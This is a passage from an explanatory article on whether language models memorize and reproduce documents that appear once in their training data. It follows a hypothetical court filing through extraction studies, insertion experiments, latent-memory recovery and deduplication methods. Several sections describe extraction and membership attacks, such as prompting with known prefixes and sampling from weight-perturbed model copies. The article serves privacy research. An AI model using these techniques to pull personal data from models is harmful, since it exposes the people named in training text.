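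These percentages are shares of the model's outputs, not the share of singletons a model can reproduce. If 7 percent of Comma's outputs match passages that occur once, those passages could be a tiny fraction of its 464-billion-token corpus. Someone looking for a particular document would also succeed much less often than the prefix column suggests. Outputs reproduced the true next 50 tokens of the prompted document in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of cases, mostly for duplicated documents, and most of the long matches came from other documents. If a person typed in the opening of Averill's filing and got back a long passage of training text, it would probably come from a different document.

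A model can still train several times on a document that occurs only once in its corpus. Comma's developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens from that 464-billion-token corpus, so it passed over the average document about four times. DFM Decoder's further training covered 30 billion tokens. About 20 billion of these came from Dynaword, which contains 6.8 billion tokens, so the model made about three passes over it.

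OLMo 3's once-only rate is low because copies of a passage in Dolma 3 often sit in near-duplicate documents next to each other, so few of the matched passages have a count of exactly one. When Barmina and colleagues counted spans with fewer than ten copies, OLMo 3's unprompted rate rose from 0.4 to 30.0 percent. The difference between Comma and OLMo 3 therefore comes from how the two corpora are built and is not evidence that the larger model memorizes fewer passages that occur once.

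The way of counting matters a great deal as well. Among Comma's unprompted outputs with a long match, the first 50 tokens of the longest match occurred once in 18 percent of cases. The whole of the longest match occurred once in 50 percent. Many spans thus begin with text that is common in the corpus and become unique only further along. The researchers' choice to count by the first 50 tokens guards against some of these, but a span could equally begin with a unique name and continue with a standard clause. (The 6.6 percent in the table is more than 18 percent of 17.7, presumably because an output can contain several long matches.)

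Barmina and colleagues did not calibrate these spans against comparable text from outside the training data. They searched the corpora for the ordinary sentences they used as prompts and found no matches of 50 tokens or more, but those sentences averaged only about 11 to 15 tokens, so hardly any were long enough to produce such a match.

In the Wikipedia comparison by Cooper and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B reproduced hardly any unseen 50-token suffixes, which is some reassurance. But the model had only one chance to match one particular suffix, whereas a 256-token output has about 200 places where a 50-token match could start, and a match with any document in the corpus counts. The matches also tended to be with text far more predictable than an encyclopedia article. The longest unprompted matches the researchers inspected were mostly licences, code and templated pages for Comma and coding exercises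 for OLMo 3. DFM Decoder's matches with Dynaword were mostly stock newspaper announcements from the 1700s and 1800s, such as notices of auctions and rentals.

All three are base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that extraction has also succeeded on deployed commercial models such as ChatGPT.

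### Four patterns that look like memorization of a singleton

Reading these once-only matches should show whether some are just predictable text. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) did this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* for Pythia 6.9B, which was trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. They drew a million passages at random from the training data and found about 9,000 that the model could continue word for word for at least 32 tokens, given a prompt of 32 tokens or fewer. They estimated how often each of 2,500 of these passages occurred by searching about a tenth of the training data for a 16-token piece of it.

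By this estimate, 94 percent of the passages occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole corpus. The researchers read the remaining 6 percent, roughly 150 passages, and sorted all of them into four patterns.

Templates made up 54 percent. These are standard texts with a few variable parts, which the prompt usually supplies. Suppose the heading of Averill's filing names her as plaintiff and Harlan Castings as defendant, and the first sentence reads, "Plaintiff Ruth Averill, by her attorneys, brings this complaint against defendant Harlan Castings." No other document contains that sentence, but a model trained on other complaints can produce it from the heading by copying the two names into the standard wording.

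Another 21 percent were variants of common text that differed in spacing, punctuation or a few words. One example in the study comes from a court document that quotes Rule 702, the US federal rule on expert testimony, with its own line breaks. An exact search treats this as a rare string, although the rule appears in many places. Likewise, if Averill's lawyer quoted a disability statute and the court's software broke the lines in odd places, an exact search would find that quotation only once.

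In 17 percent of cases, the passage continued a sequence that the prompt had started, such as rows of numbers that go up by one. Huang and colleagues call this induction. A schedule of Averill's lost wages, for example, might have one row per week, with each date seven days after the last and the same amount in every row. A model given the first three rows could fill in the other forty.

The last 8 percent were compositions, which join common pieces in sequence by a rule that is clear from the prompt. In one example, a medical text lists abbreviations of liver enzymes and spells out each name. Averill's filing might similarly list the agencies and statutes it mentions, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission after "EEOC" and the Americans with Disabilities Act after "ADA". Each entry is common knowledge, and only their order is specific to this filing.

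A model can produce templates, sequences and compositions without having memorized the passage, but with variants it has memorized the text from other copies. Huang and colleagues tested checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. For their examples, a checkpoint from before the model trained on the passage could already produce it or a close variant. This is an unusually good control for a singleton because it compares the same model on the same passage before and after training on it.

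None of the four patterns fits Averill's seizure on the factory floor, and none would do her much harm. Under these patterns, a model completing her filing would produce only what the person prompting it had already typed, what follows from that by a simple rule, or wording that is already public.

The annotation covers only one model, and its rare group was not limited to singletons, since it could include passages with as many as 20 or so occurrences. The sample is also small. If none of about 150 passages was a genuine case, the true share could still be as high as 2 percent by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Rare passages that the model could continue were about 1 in 2,000 of those tested, so genuine cases could be up to about 1 in 100,000. The training data contain more than a billion passages of that length, so there could be thousands of genuine cases that the annotators never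 saw.

### Which findings survive

The random strings from GPT-2 are the strongest evidence, because an identifier with more than 10¹⁵ possible values is not a template or a sequence and has no common variants. They show that a model can memorize a string from one document, but not that one exposure is enough, since the strings were repeated within pages and training ran for 12 epochs. The chat-room usernames are weaker evidence of memorization from one exposure than they first appear, because chat logs usually print a username beside every message.

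The results from the extraction challenge are much harder to interpret. All four patterns can occur among 100-token strings with a count of one, and one would expect to find them among the benchmark's easy targets. Some of the suffixes that GPT-Neo got right may be real memorization of unique text, but we can't tell how many without a control model or an earlier checkpoint.

Something similar holds for Comma's 6.6 and 5.1 percent. Without any prompt, the model clearly outputs long passages that have only one exact match in its corpus, but it is uncertain whether it memorized them from that occurrence. Much of what the inspection found was licences with a changed name, templated pages and formulaic newspaper notices, which Huang and colleagues would classify as templates or variants. However, the inspection covered the longest matches of every kind, so the once-only matches could be a different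 mixture. Reading a few hundred of the once-only matches and searching for near-duplicates of each would do much to settle the question.

None of these studies documents a model reproducing a paragraph of ordinary prose that had one copy, no near-duplicate and one exposure, which is the case that matters most to Averill. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because a researcher who counts copies afterwards has to find such a paragraph among billions and then rule out every altered copy. Researchers avoid both problems by inserting text into the training data that the corpus does not already contain. Huang and colleagues also did this, using passages published after the Pile was compiled and showing each to the model once.

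## Experiments that insert a document into training a known number of times

Researchers who insert a passage into the training data know how often and when the model trained on it, and they can hold back similar passages for comparison. They can therefore measure the effect of a single exposure even when that effect is far too small to make the passage extractable.

### What one exposure does to the weights

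Suppose Ruth Averill's filing is in the batch that a model trains on at step t. The training software computes the filing's gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how a small change in that weight would change the loss on the filing. It then averages this with the gradients of the other texts in the batch. For n texts of equal length, the average is

gₜ = (1/n) · [∇ℓ(x₁; θₜ) + … + ∇ℓ(xₙ; θₜ)]

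where θₜ stands for the weights before the step and ℓ(xᵢ; θₜ) for the loss on text i. In the simplest form of training, the new weights are

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · gₜ

The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets how far the weights move.

Any one document contributes very little to the average. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of language models built to study memorization. Each training batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so a filing of 1,000 tokens would supply about 1/2,100 of the average. Only part of that contribution would be specific to Averill, since the model also learns English grammar and legal phrasing from other texts.

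Most developers use an optimizer such as Adam, which does not apply the average directly. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, m (the momentum), and another of their squares, v:

mₜ = β₁ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) · gₜ

vₜ = β₂ · vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) · gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

Dividing by √vₜ makes step sizes more similar across weights, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Real training adds a few refinements, such as a correction for the first steps, because the running averages start at zero. Wei and colleagues set β₁ to 0.9. If v stays roughly constant, a tenth of the filing's contribution takes effect at the step that trains on it, about half within seven steps and 90 percent within 22. The filing therefore keeps contributing to weight updates for a while after the model has moved on to other texts.

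Each later batch changes the same weights, mostly in directions unrelated to the filing, which partly overwrites what the model learned from it. The shorter of the Hubble training runs had 48,000 updates, so a document seen halfway through would have about 24,000 updates after it.

### One insertion, followed for 200 steps

Huang and colleagues measured how the effect of a single exposure rose and fell. They started with Pythia models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that had already trained for 80,000 steps. They put one new passage into the next batch, continued training for 200 steps and tested the model every 10 steps. Each passage had 256 tokens and overlapped with the Pile by fewer than 50 characters. They did this for 16 passages, then again with each passage's tokens in random order.

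The test gave the model many chances to reproduce the passage. The researchers prompted it with stretches of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens from anywhere in the passage, about 900 possible prompts in all, and recorded the longest run of correct tokens that any prompt produced under greedy decoding. They left out prompts that already contained the start of the answer.

Recall peaked between 25 and 100 steps after the insertion. At the peak, the larger model reproduced 12 ± 3.7 tokens, or about nine words, with a batch size of 128. Larger batches reduced this significantly, as expected when each text has a smaller share of the average. For the shuffled passages, the peak was about 5 tokens regardless of model or batch size. Pythia's actual pretraining used batches of 1,024. Huang and colleagues conclude that at that batch size, a model smaller than 6.9 billion parameters is extremely unlikely to memorize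 an arbitrary passage word for word from one exposure.

Nine words of Averill's fourth paragraph might be "was standing at the press when she lost consciousness". To extract them, someone would have to try hundreds of prompts containing other words from the same paragraph, soon after the model had trained on the filing.

The researchers think the peak probably comes late because of momentum. Momentum explains a peak at 25 steps better than one at 100, since with a β₁ of 0.9, more than 90 percent of a gradient's contribution has taken effect by step 25.

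The single-insertion experiment probably overstates the effect of one exposure in ordinary pretraining. Huang and colleagues warn that a new optimizer gives the first few batches too much influence. They avoided this in their other experiments by first running the optimizer on a million examples, but here they used a new optimizer and put the passage in the first batch. A model could also guess some of the 12 tokens without having seen the passage. In a related experiment with repeated insertions into the training data of a 160-million-parameter model, an otherwise similar model that had not trained on the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens the first model had memorized.

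However, these are small models from 2023, and the same study suggests that better models memorize more. When Huang and colleagues repeatedly inserted passages into the training of models that had already trained for 1,000, 10,000 or 80,000 steps, the models that had trained longer memorized longer stretches. The model with 2.8 billion parameters also memorized more after 20 exposures than the one with 160 million did after 40. The much larger models of 2026 could therefore memorize more than twelve tokens.

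### Court records with 0 to 256 copies

Huang and colleagues started with models that others had trained, inserted passages into further training, and followed each passage for only 200 steps. Wei and colleagues trained their models from scratch on data that included the inserted texts, so they could test what remained at the end of pretraining.

Their eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The "standard" models trained only on web text, and the "perturbed" models trained on the same web text with passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions inserted. The researchers randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, but left out some of these levels for smaller data sets. For each type of text, they aimed to have more than 1,000 texts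 with zero copies and more than 1,000 with one.

To keep the counts accurate, they also removed 7,540 documents from the already deduplicated web text because these overlapped heavily with the texts they planned to insert. They placed each copy between two ordinary documents, never split it across training sequences, and never put it in the same sequence as another inserted text. Together, the copies made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus. The models trained on the data only once, so each copy counted as one exposure.

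Random assignment solves a problem in the previous section's studies, where a model might have completed a rare passage only because the passage was easy to predict. In Hubble, the texts with no copies are a matched comparison for the texts with one, and the standard models show how well a similar model does on the same texts without having trained on any of them.

The inserted biographies most like Averill's filing come from records of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints by individuals against states. Wei and colleagues took the opening sentences, which describe the applicant, and inserted them as short biographies. Other researchers had already marked the personal details in these records. The attack gave the model a biography up to one of those details and let it continue. The attack succeeded by one measure if the correct detail appeared anywhere in the output,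 and by a stricter measure only if the output began with it. The attacker needed no access to the model's weights.

With 16 copies, the attack was nearly 100 percent accurate against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues plot the result for one copy but do not give the number. Others can calculate it, because Allegro Lab's *Hubble* release includes the models, the inserted records and the code for the test. The effect of a single copy is the difference in accuracy between one copy and none, since a model can often guess a detail such as an applicant's nationality from a name.

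To succeed in this test, an attacker must already know the text that comes before the private detail. If the opening of Averill's filing read "Plaintiff Ruth Averill, a machine operator, lives at 41 Coldwater Lane", the attacker would type everything through "lives at" to get the address. Someone who has that much of the sentence probably has the filing. The test also covers only the opening sentences of each record, so it doesn't measure how well a model remembers a detail like the seizure, which comes in the fourth paragraph of a longer document.

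To test how well an attacker with less information would do, Wei and colleagues also inserted biographies of fictional people, each giving a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a long random identifier. Models were most accurate when the prompt included everything before the missing detail, and significantly less accurate when it contained only the person's name. The difference was clearest for the random identifier, which models could reproduce from the full preceding text for biographies with many copies, but replaced with a generic sentence when given only the name.

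Email addresses were an exception, since models reproduced them accurately with every kind of prompt. Some may have been easy to guess, though. The study's sample biography, for example, gives Dora Sloan the address dora@gmail.com. Models did worse on occupations. Even after training on many copies, a model given only the name and nationality picked the right occupation from a list of candidates less than half the time. A model can therefore memorize one fact from a document and not another, so a tester who fails to extract Averill's address has learned little about whether the model would disclose her epilepsy.

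The researchers also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies instead of exact copies. When the prompt included all the other details, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing one 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for exact copies. But when the prompt gave only a name, the model trained on reworded versions did better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many versions. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to retrieve with a short prompt, but a singleton has only one wording.

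### What loss shows before exact matching does

Whether a few copies leave a detectable trace depends on the test. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from recent Wikipedia articles and tested the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. At four copies, the model's loss on the passages was significantly lower than on passages it had not trained on. But when they prompted it with 50 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 100 exactly, the difference appeared only at 16 copies, because one wrong token fails the test.

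One exposure to a text can change what a model does, at least on average over many short texts. Models trained on 100 billion tokens scored higher on questions from three standard benchmarks, PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, when the training data had included one copy of the question and its answer. PopQA requires the model to write the answers to factual questions itself, while HellaSwag and PIQA have it choose between possible endings or solutions. Detecting the change for one particular text is much harder, and membership tests on Hubble's single-copy texts did little better than guessing, as a later section explains.

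Wei and colleagues also used the inserted book passages to test whether obscurity protects a text. They took some passages from popular books and others from books that few people download, expecting models to memorize the popular ones better because the web contains more discussion of them. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones only a slight one. So for the same number of copies, Averill's case gets little protection from the mere fact that nobody else has written about it.

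An exact-match test can also fail because of where the prefix sits in the context window, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* reports another insertion experiment, with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on 83 billion tokens that included public-domain books at controlled frequencies. Verbatim recall was strongest for short prefixes taken from the start of the window. It fell sharply when the prefix began further in, and longer prefixes also reduced it, the opposite of the usual pattern described earlier. In ordinary pretraining, software packs many documents into each window, so Averill's filing could begin almost anywhere in one.

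### Dilution and forgetting

On nearly all of Wei and colleagues' tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in models trained on 100 billion. They call this dilution, because the same inserted texts make up a fifth as much of the larger training set.

Each copy made up the same share of its batch in both cases, because the batch size did not change. The difference must therefore come from the rest of training. With 238,500 updates instead of 48,000, repeated copies are about five times further apart, and a text seen only once is followed by about 119,000 updates on average instead of 24,000. The model also gets better at predicting text in general, which may leave less to learn from any one passage. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

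To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The model that received all the texts in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. The model that received them in the last quarter memorized more than the regular model, whose insertions were spread across the whole run.

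The researchers tested the model during training on Wikipedia passages and news sentences that each appeared 256 times. Its memory of them improved while it was training on the copies, peaked once it had seen them all, and then decayed. If what the model learned from 256 exposures in the first quarter of training can fade this much, a single exposure at that stage is unlikely to have much lasting effect on a model of this size.

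The model retained late insertions better even though the learning rate was lower by then. Wei and colleagues lowered the rate gradually over the run, as is common, from 0.0004 to 0.00004. By the middle of the last quarter, it was about a seventh of its value in the middle of the first, so a late exposure changed the weights much less. But fewer updates followed a late exposure, and those updates were also small, so they overwrote less.

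Two models could therefore train on identical data, including one copy of Averill's filing, and retain different amounts of it because the filing came early in one run and late in the other. Wei and colleagues recommend placing data known to be sensitive early in training, but few developers will know that a single court page among billions of documents is sensitive.

### Passages that seem forgotten

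A model may retain more than its outputs show. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied text that a model appeared to forget and later produced again without being trained on it again. They used Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, two openly released models whose developers published the order of the training data and many checkpoints. They chose passages that appeared once in deduplicated data and that an ordinary compression program could shrink by no more than 20 percent, which excluded simple lists and repeated patterns.

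At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model 32 tokens from a passage and used edit distance to compare its next 64 tokens with the true text. For the great majority of passages, the output was never close to the original. For others, the distance rose and fell between checkpoints, with no overall upward trend. Some outputs were more than 50 edits from the original at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 edits away at some point in the following 10,000 steps. The researchers call these latent memories.

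They then tried to recover the latent memories at the earlier checkpoint:

1. Make 200 copies of the model, adding a small amount of random noise to every weight in each copy.
2. Give all 200 the same 32-token prompt.
3. Keep the output closest to the true text.

This recovered many of the latent passages, but not passages that the model had never reproduced or had not yet trained on. Drawing 200 samples from the unaltered model at each of four temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model chooses tokens) did not reliably recover the latent passages. However, 200 samples is a small number for probabilistic extraction, so the passages might still have appeared with many more.

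Recovery by this method requires access to the weights, so people who can only send prompts to a company's chatbot can't use it. Anyone can do it with a downloaded model, but choosing the best of 200 outputs also requires the true text. Averill has an easier option if she can get token probabilities from the model, because she can then calculate its loss on her filing without altering any weights. Duan and colleagues found that latent passages had much lower loss than passages the model had not memorized.

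It is less certain that these memories come from a single exposure. One of the two passages printed in the study is from a chat log in which a bot on an Ubuntu channel tells a user, in Spanish, where to find help in Spanish. At later checkpoints, the model produced a different version of the message, including a command for joining the Spanish channel that is not in the original passage, so it had probably learned the message from other chat logs. The second passage, a blog's disclaimer about product claims, also looks like standard wording. Both resemble the variants and templates that Huang and colleagues found among supposedly unique passages.

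Duan and colleagues repeated part of their analysis after excluding passages that shared 30 or more tokens with another training text, but a standard message with small changes could pass that filter. Their comparison with unseen passages is also inconclusive, because they selected the latent passages for having been reproducible by the model at some point and did not select the unseen ones that way. A stricter comparison would use unseen passages that the model could already nearly complete, and check whether noise recovered those as well.

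Memory decayed in the Hubble study but not in Duan and colleagues' study, possibly because the two followed different texts. Wei and colleagues tracked passages with 256 copies, which the model had learned well and could therefore forget. Most of Duan and colleagues' passages were not memorized at the first checkpoint, so their average had little room to get worse. Their Pythia checkpoints were also thousands of steps apart, while Huang and colleagues saw recall from one exposure peak within 100 steps, so much of the forgetting could have happened before the first test.

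### Counterfactual memorization

All these experiments try to estimate how a model would treat a text if it had never trained on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned that comparison into a definition. For a document x,

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a random subset of the available documents, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model predicts x. The first term is the average of M over models trained on x, and the second is the average over models trained without it. For M, Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens for which the model's first choice was correct, given the true preceding text. If models trained on Averill's filing got 58 percent of its tokens right and models trained without it got 30 percent, the filing's counterfactual memorization would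 be 0.28.

For each of three data sets of about 2.1 million documents, the researchers trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the data. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to score every document without training new models for each one. Each model had only about 112 million parameters. Repeating the procedure with a large commercial model would be far too expensive.

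Text with many near-duplicates scored low. Two formulaic reports about new stock options, which differed mainly in the company, dates and prices, each scored about 0.036. A model that never trained on one of them could predict it well from similar reports, so including it made little difference. A news story about a Texas student's suspension from school scored 0.28, and an old press release in capital letters scored 0.65. The models could not have learned the details in these two documents from anything else in the data, so their predictions depended much more on whether they had trained on the document.

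This is why counterfactual memorization can be highest for rare text, even though extraction works best on text with many copies. In Averill's filing, the standard opening would score low and the account of her seizure much higher. But rare text does not always score high. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because the models predicted them poorly even after training on them.

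Text can also score high without being extractable. A model that predicts 58 percent of tokens correctly when given the correct preceding words will usually make a mistake within a few words when it writes on its own. Huang and colleagues saw a similar gap between prediction and extraction when they inserted passages repeatedly. When a model did memorize a shuffled passage, its predictions improved faster on that passage than on normal prose, but models generally reproduced shorter stretches of shuffled text than of the originals.

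Zhang and colleagues trained each model for 60 epochs, so a document with one copy was seen 60 times, and the models began to overfit after about five epochs. Their scores show which kinds of document are most affected by being included in the training data, but the effect would be much smaller after one pass.

The definition can also understate the risk when a text has several versions. If the court's website, a legal database and a local newspaper all carry Averill's fourth paragraph, removing just one of them from the training data changes the model's predictions very little. Each version scores low, even if the model can reproduce the paragraph. To measure what the model learned about her from all three, a tester would have to compare it with a model trained without any of them.

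## Copies, near-copies and what deduplication removes

Court records often spread beyond the court's own website, so a filing that looks unique there may have other copies in the training data. Developers delete many duplicates before training, but their software compares wording and can miss a copy with a few altered words or a newspaper story that quotes one paragraph.

### How one filing becomes several

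Suppose a docket site, which republishes court records for lawyers to search, copies Ruth Averill's filing and adds a case number at the top. A second site mirrors the first. A reporter quotes her fourth paragraph, about the seizure, and a news agency sells the story to thirty local papers. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports many repeated stories of this kind in two collections of news text. One pair differed only in the opening words, "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one version and "(AP)" in the other.

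Judges also copy text. A ruling usually sets out the facts, sometimes in the words of the complaint, and later rulings quote earlier ones. *VerbCL* (2021) presents a data set of verbatim quotations in US case law. Its text came from CourtListener, the nonprofit Free Law Project's free archive. The archive groups opinions by case, because several courts may rule on the same dispute and one court may issue several opinions. If Averill's employer appealed, the account of her seizure could appear in both courts' rulings.

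Repeated crawling creates copies of a page even when nobody republishes it. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive supplies much of the web text in training corpora, crawls the web repeatedly and releases each crawl as a separate snapshot. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) searched 52 snapshots for openly licensed pages when they built the collection behind the Comma model, described in *The Common Pile v0.1*. A page that stays online for years can appear in many of those snapshots, slightly altered each time the site changes its menus.

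### Court records in known training sets

The Common Pile also takes court records directly from legal archives, including 40 million pages of US federal and state decisions from the Caselaw Access Project and about 900,000 cases from CourtListener. Both sources consist mainly of judges' decisions, so they probably wouldn't include Averill's filing, but they could include a ruling that quoted her fourth paragraph. Someone who searched the corpus for the filing and found nothing might wrongly conclude that Comma had never trained on the paragraph.

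Anyone can download CourtListener's data in bulk, so several projects can start from the same rulings. The raw text needs cleaning, which according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) includes correcting scanning errors, removing boilerplate and fixing formatting. If two projects clean the same ruling differently, a developer who combines their data sets gets near-duplicates.

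The Pile of Law, a 256-gigabyte collection from 35 legal and administrative sources, includes documents filed by the parties themselves. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pile of Law* that these documents have only the privacy protection that the courts gave them. In US federal civil cases, birth dates and identity and account numbers must stay out of public filings, but names and the facts of the case remain public unless a judge seals them. Under such rules, Averill's name, address and epilepsy would stay in the text.

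Henderson and colleagues also reviewed how five major pretraining projects, including GPT-3 and the Pile, filtered their data. All five removed duplicates, but none explicitly filtered out sensitive personal information. The Common Pile replaces email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, but this would still leave Averill's street address and diagnosis.

### Many exposures from one copy

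Deduplication does not change how often a document repeats its own contents, such as Averill's name in her filing. Lee and colleagues' exact-match method deletes passages of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document, and a name is much shorter.

Developers also repeat data on purpose. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) notes that GPT-3's developers trained more heavily on the data they considered high quality. Comma's developers did the same, so although the model made about four passes over its data on average, the number varied widely between sources. They trained a small test model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. They assumed that the smaller sources were high quality and set them to six passes per trillion tokens. For the version of Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens, they ran through the same mixture about twice, which came to as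 many as 16 passes for some sources. The model could therefore train on a document 16 times even if the dataset contained only one copy of it.

When data are scarce, the number of passes can be far higher. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that models with 146 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens from C4, a large corpus of web text, predicted new text best after 59 passes over the data. This was true whether or not the researchers had first removed additional duplicates.

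### Finding exact copies with a suffix array

Comparing every document with every other would take far too long for a corpus of billions. Lee and colleagues found exact copies with a suffix array, which sorts the corpus so that repeated passages end up side by side:

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence of tokens.
2. Treat every position as the start of a string that runs to the end of the sequence. These strings are the suffixes.
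3. Sort the suffixes alphabetically and store the result as a list of starting positions.
4. Go through the list once, comparing each suffix with the next. Two suffixes that begin with the same passage will be neighbours.
5. Where neighbours from different documents share at least their first 50 tokens, delete the shared passage from one of the two documents.

For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word.

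Lee and colleagues chose 50 tokens cautiously. They read matches of 25 tokens, found none that were coincidences, and doubled the length.

This method can find a quotation inside an otherwise different document. If Averill's fourth paragraph has 100 words, or about 135 tokens, and a newspaper prints it in full, the software will delete it from either the filing or the newspaper story. But if the newspaper changes a word every 40 tokens, no shared run reaches 50 tokens, so both versions stay.

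### Finding near-copies with MinHash

MinHash compares whole documents and tolerates small differences. It first splits each document into overlapping runs of words. With runs of five words, the first covers words 1 to 5, the second words 2 to 6, and so on. The similarity s of two documents, known as the Jaccard index, is the number of distinct runs that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one.

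To estimate s without comparing the full texts, the software does the following:

1. Apply a hash function, which turns any run of words into an effectively random number, to every run in a document, and keep only the smallest number.
2. Repeat this with many different hash functions. The resulting list of smallest numbers is the document's signature.
3. Divide the signature into b bands of r numbers each. (The r numbers in a band are its rows.)
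4. Mark two documents as possible duplicates if all r numbers agree in at least one band.
5. Compare the marked pairs more carefully, and keep only one document from each group of duplicates.

The method works because two documents have the same smallest number with probability s. Of all the runs in either document, each is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the documents agree only if that run is in both. All r numbers in a band therefore agree with probability sʳ. The chance that no band agrees completely is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the chance of marking the pair is

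1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With b = 20 and r = 5, two documents with s = 0.8 agree throughout a given band with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance that all 20 bands fail is 0.67²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the software marks the pair with a probability of about 0.9996. Lee and colleagues used much longer signatures, with 450 bands of 20 numbers, which separate similar from dissimilar documents more sharply:

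| Similarity s | Chance of marking the pair, 20 bands of 5 | Chance of marking the pair, 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.995 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.0004 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | practically 0 |

A pair with s = 0.5 has almost an even chance of being marked in the first design, so the closer comparison in step 5 matters. Lee and colleagues counted a marked pair as duplicates only if the texts also had an edit similarity above 0.8, meaning that the number of edits needed to turn one into the other was less than a fifth of the longer text's length.

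Averill's filing has about 740 words, and so 736 runs of five words. If the docket site's copy has ten scattered scanning errors, each error changes five runs. The two versions still share 686 of 786 distinct runs, so s is 0.87 and the software will almost certainly catch the copy. A 500-word newspaper story that quotes her 100-word paragraph shares only 96 runs with the filing, so s is below 0.09. With 20 bands of 5, the chance of marking that pair as duplicates is below 1 in 10,000. MinHash would keep both documents, and the model would train on the paragraph twice.

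MinHash can also delete documents that are not really copies. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in C4 were computer-generated pages that differed only in details such as places, products and dates. The software can treat legal forms as duplicates too. Suppose Averill's lawyer used the same template for her and a colleague, changing only the names, dates and injuries. The software might keep only one of the filings, and it would be a matter of chance which woman's details reached the model.

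### What deduplication did to memorized output

Lee and colleagues tested both methods by training models of 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and measured the share of output tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens from the training data:

| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
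| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated 50-token passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

The reported reductions in copying from deduplication range from about sixfold to fourteenfold, and are usually summarized as tenfold. In both models trained on deduplicated data, the copied share rose during the second epoch. This rise may be noise, because each figure comes from a single model, but it would also be expected if a second exposure makes the remaining text easier to reproduce.

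Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data and how often it appeared in large amounts of text generated by several models. The models generated sequences with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as sequences with one. A model that perfectly memorized its data and drew from it at random would generate them only ten times as often. Doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often the models generated sequences with any given number of copies, including one.

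They also generated a million texts from each of two of Lee and colleagues' models. The model trained on the original C4 data reproduced about 1.4 million different 400-character training sequences. The model trained on C4 with repeated 50-token passages removed reproduced about 68,000, roughly a twentieth as many.

The thousandfold difference cannot be attributed to copying alone, because nobody assigned the number of copies at random. Text copied ten times is often standard wording, which is easier to predict and tends to have altered copies that an exact count misses. A hundred characters is also only 20 to 25 tokens, so a model could produce some of the sequences without having memorized them. The Hubble experiments did assign copy counts at random, and they confirm that more copies lead to more memorization.

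Extraction rates rise more gently with the number of copies, following a log-linear curve in the GPT-Neo tests. This is compatible with a thousandfold increase in how often a passage appears unprompted, because a passage whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million appears 1,000 times as often but is still very hard to extract.

Carlini and colleagues tested the three C4 models with prompts from the training data and confirmed that deduplication reduces memorization. But they suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates, partly because "duplicate" has several valid definitions. Xiong and colleagues note that it is also uncertain whether duplication affects prose and other kinds of data, such as code, to the same degree.

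### What an altered copy is worth

A copy that escapes deduplication matters only if the model learns from it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much altered copies, which they call fuzzy duplicates, add to the memorization of an original. They wrote 100-token canaries, inserted each one into training data along with altered versions, and continued training four small models on that data. They then tested how well a membership attack could tell these canaries from others they had left out, and worked out how many exact copies would have produced the same result.

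| Change to the 100-token copy | Value, as a share of an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
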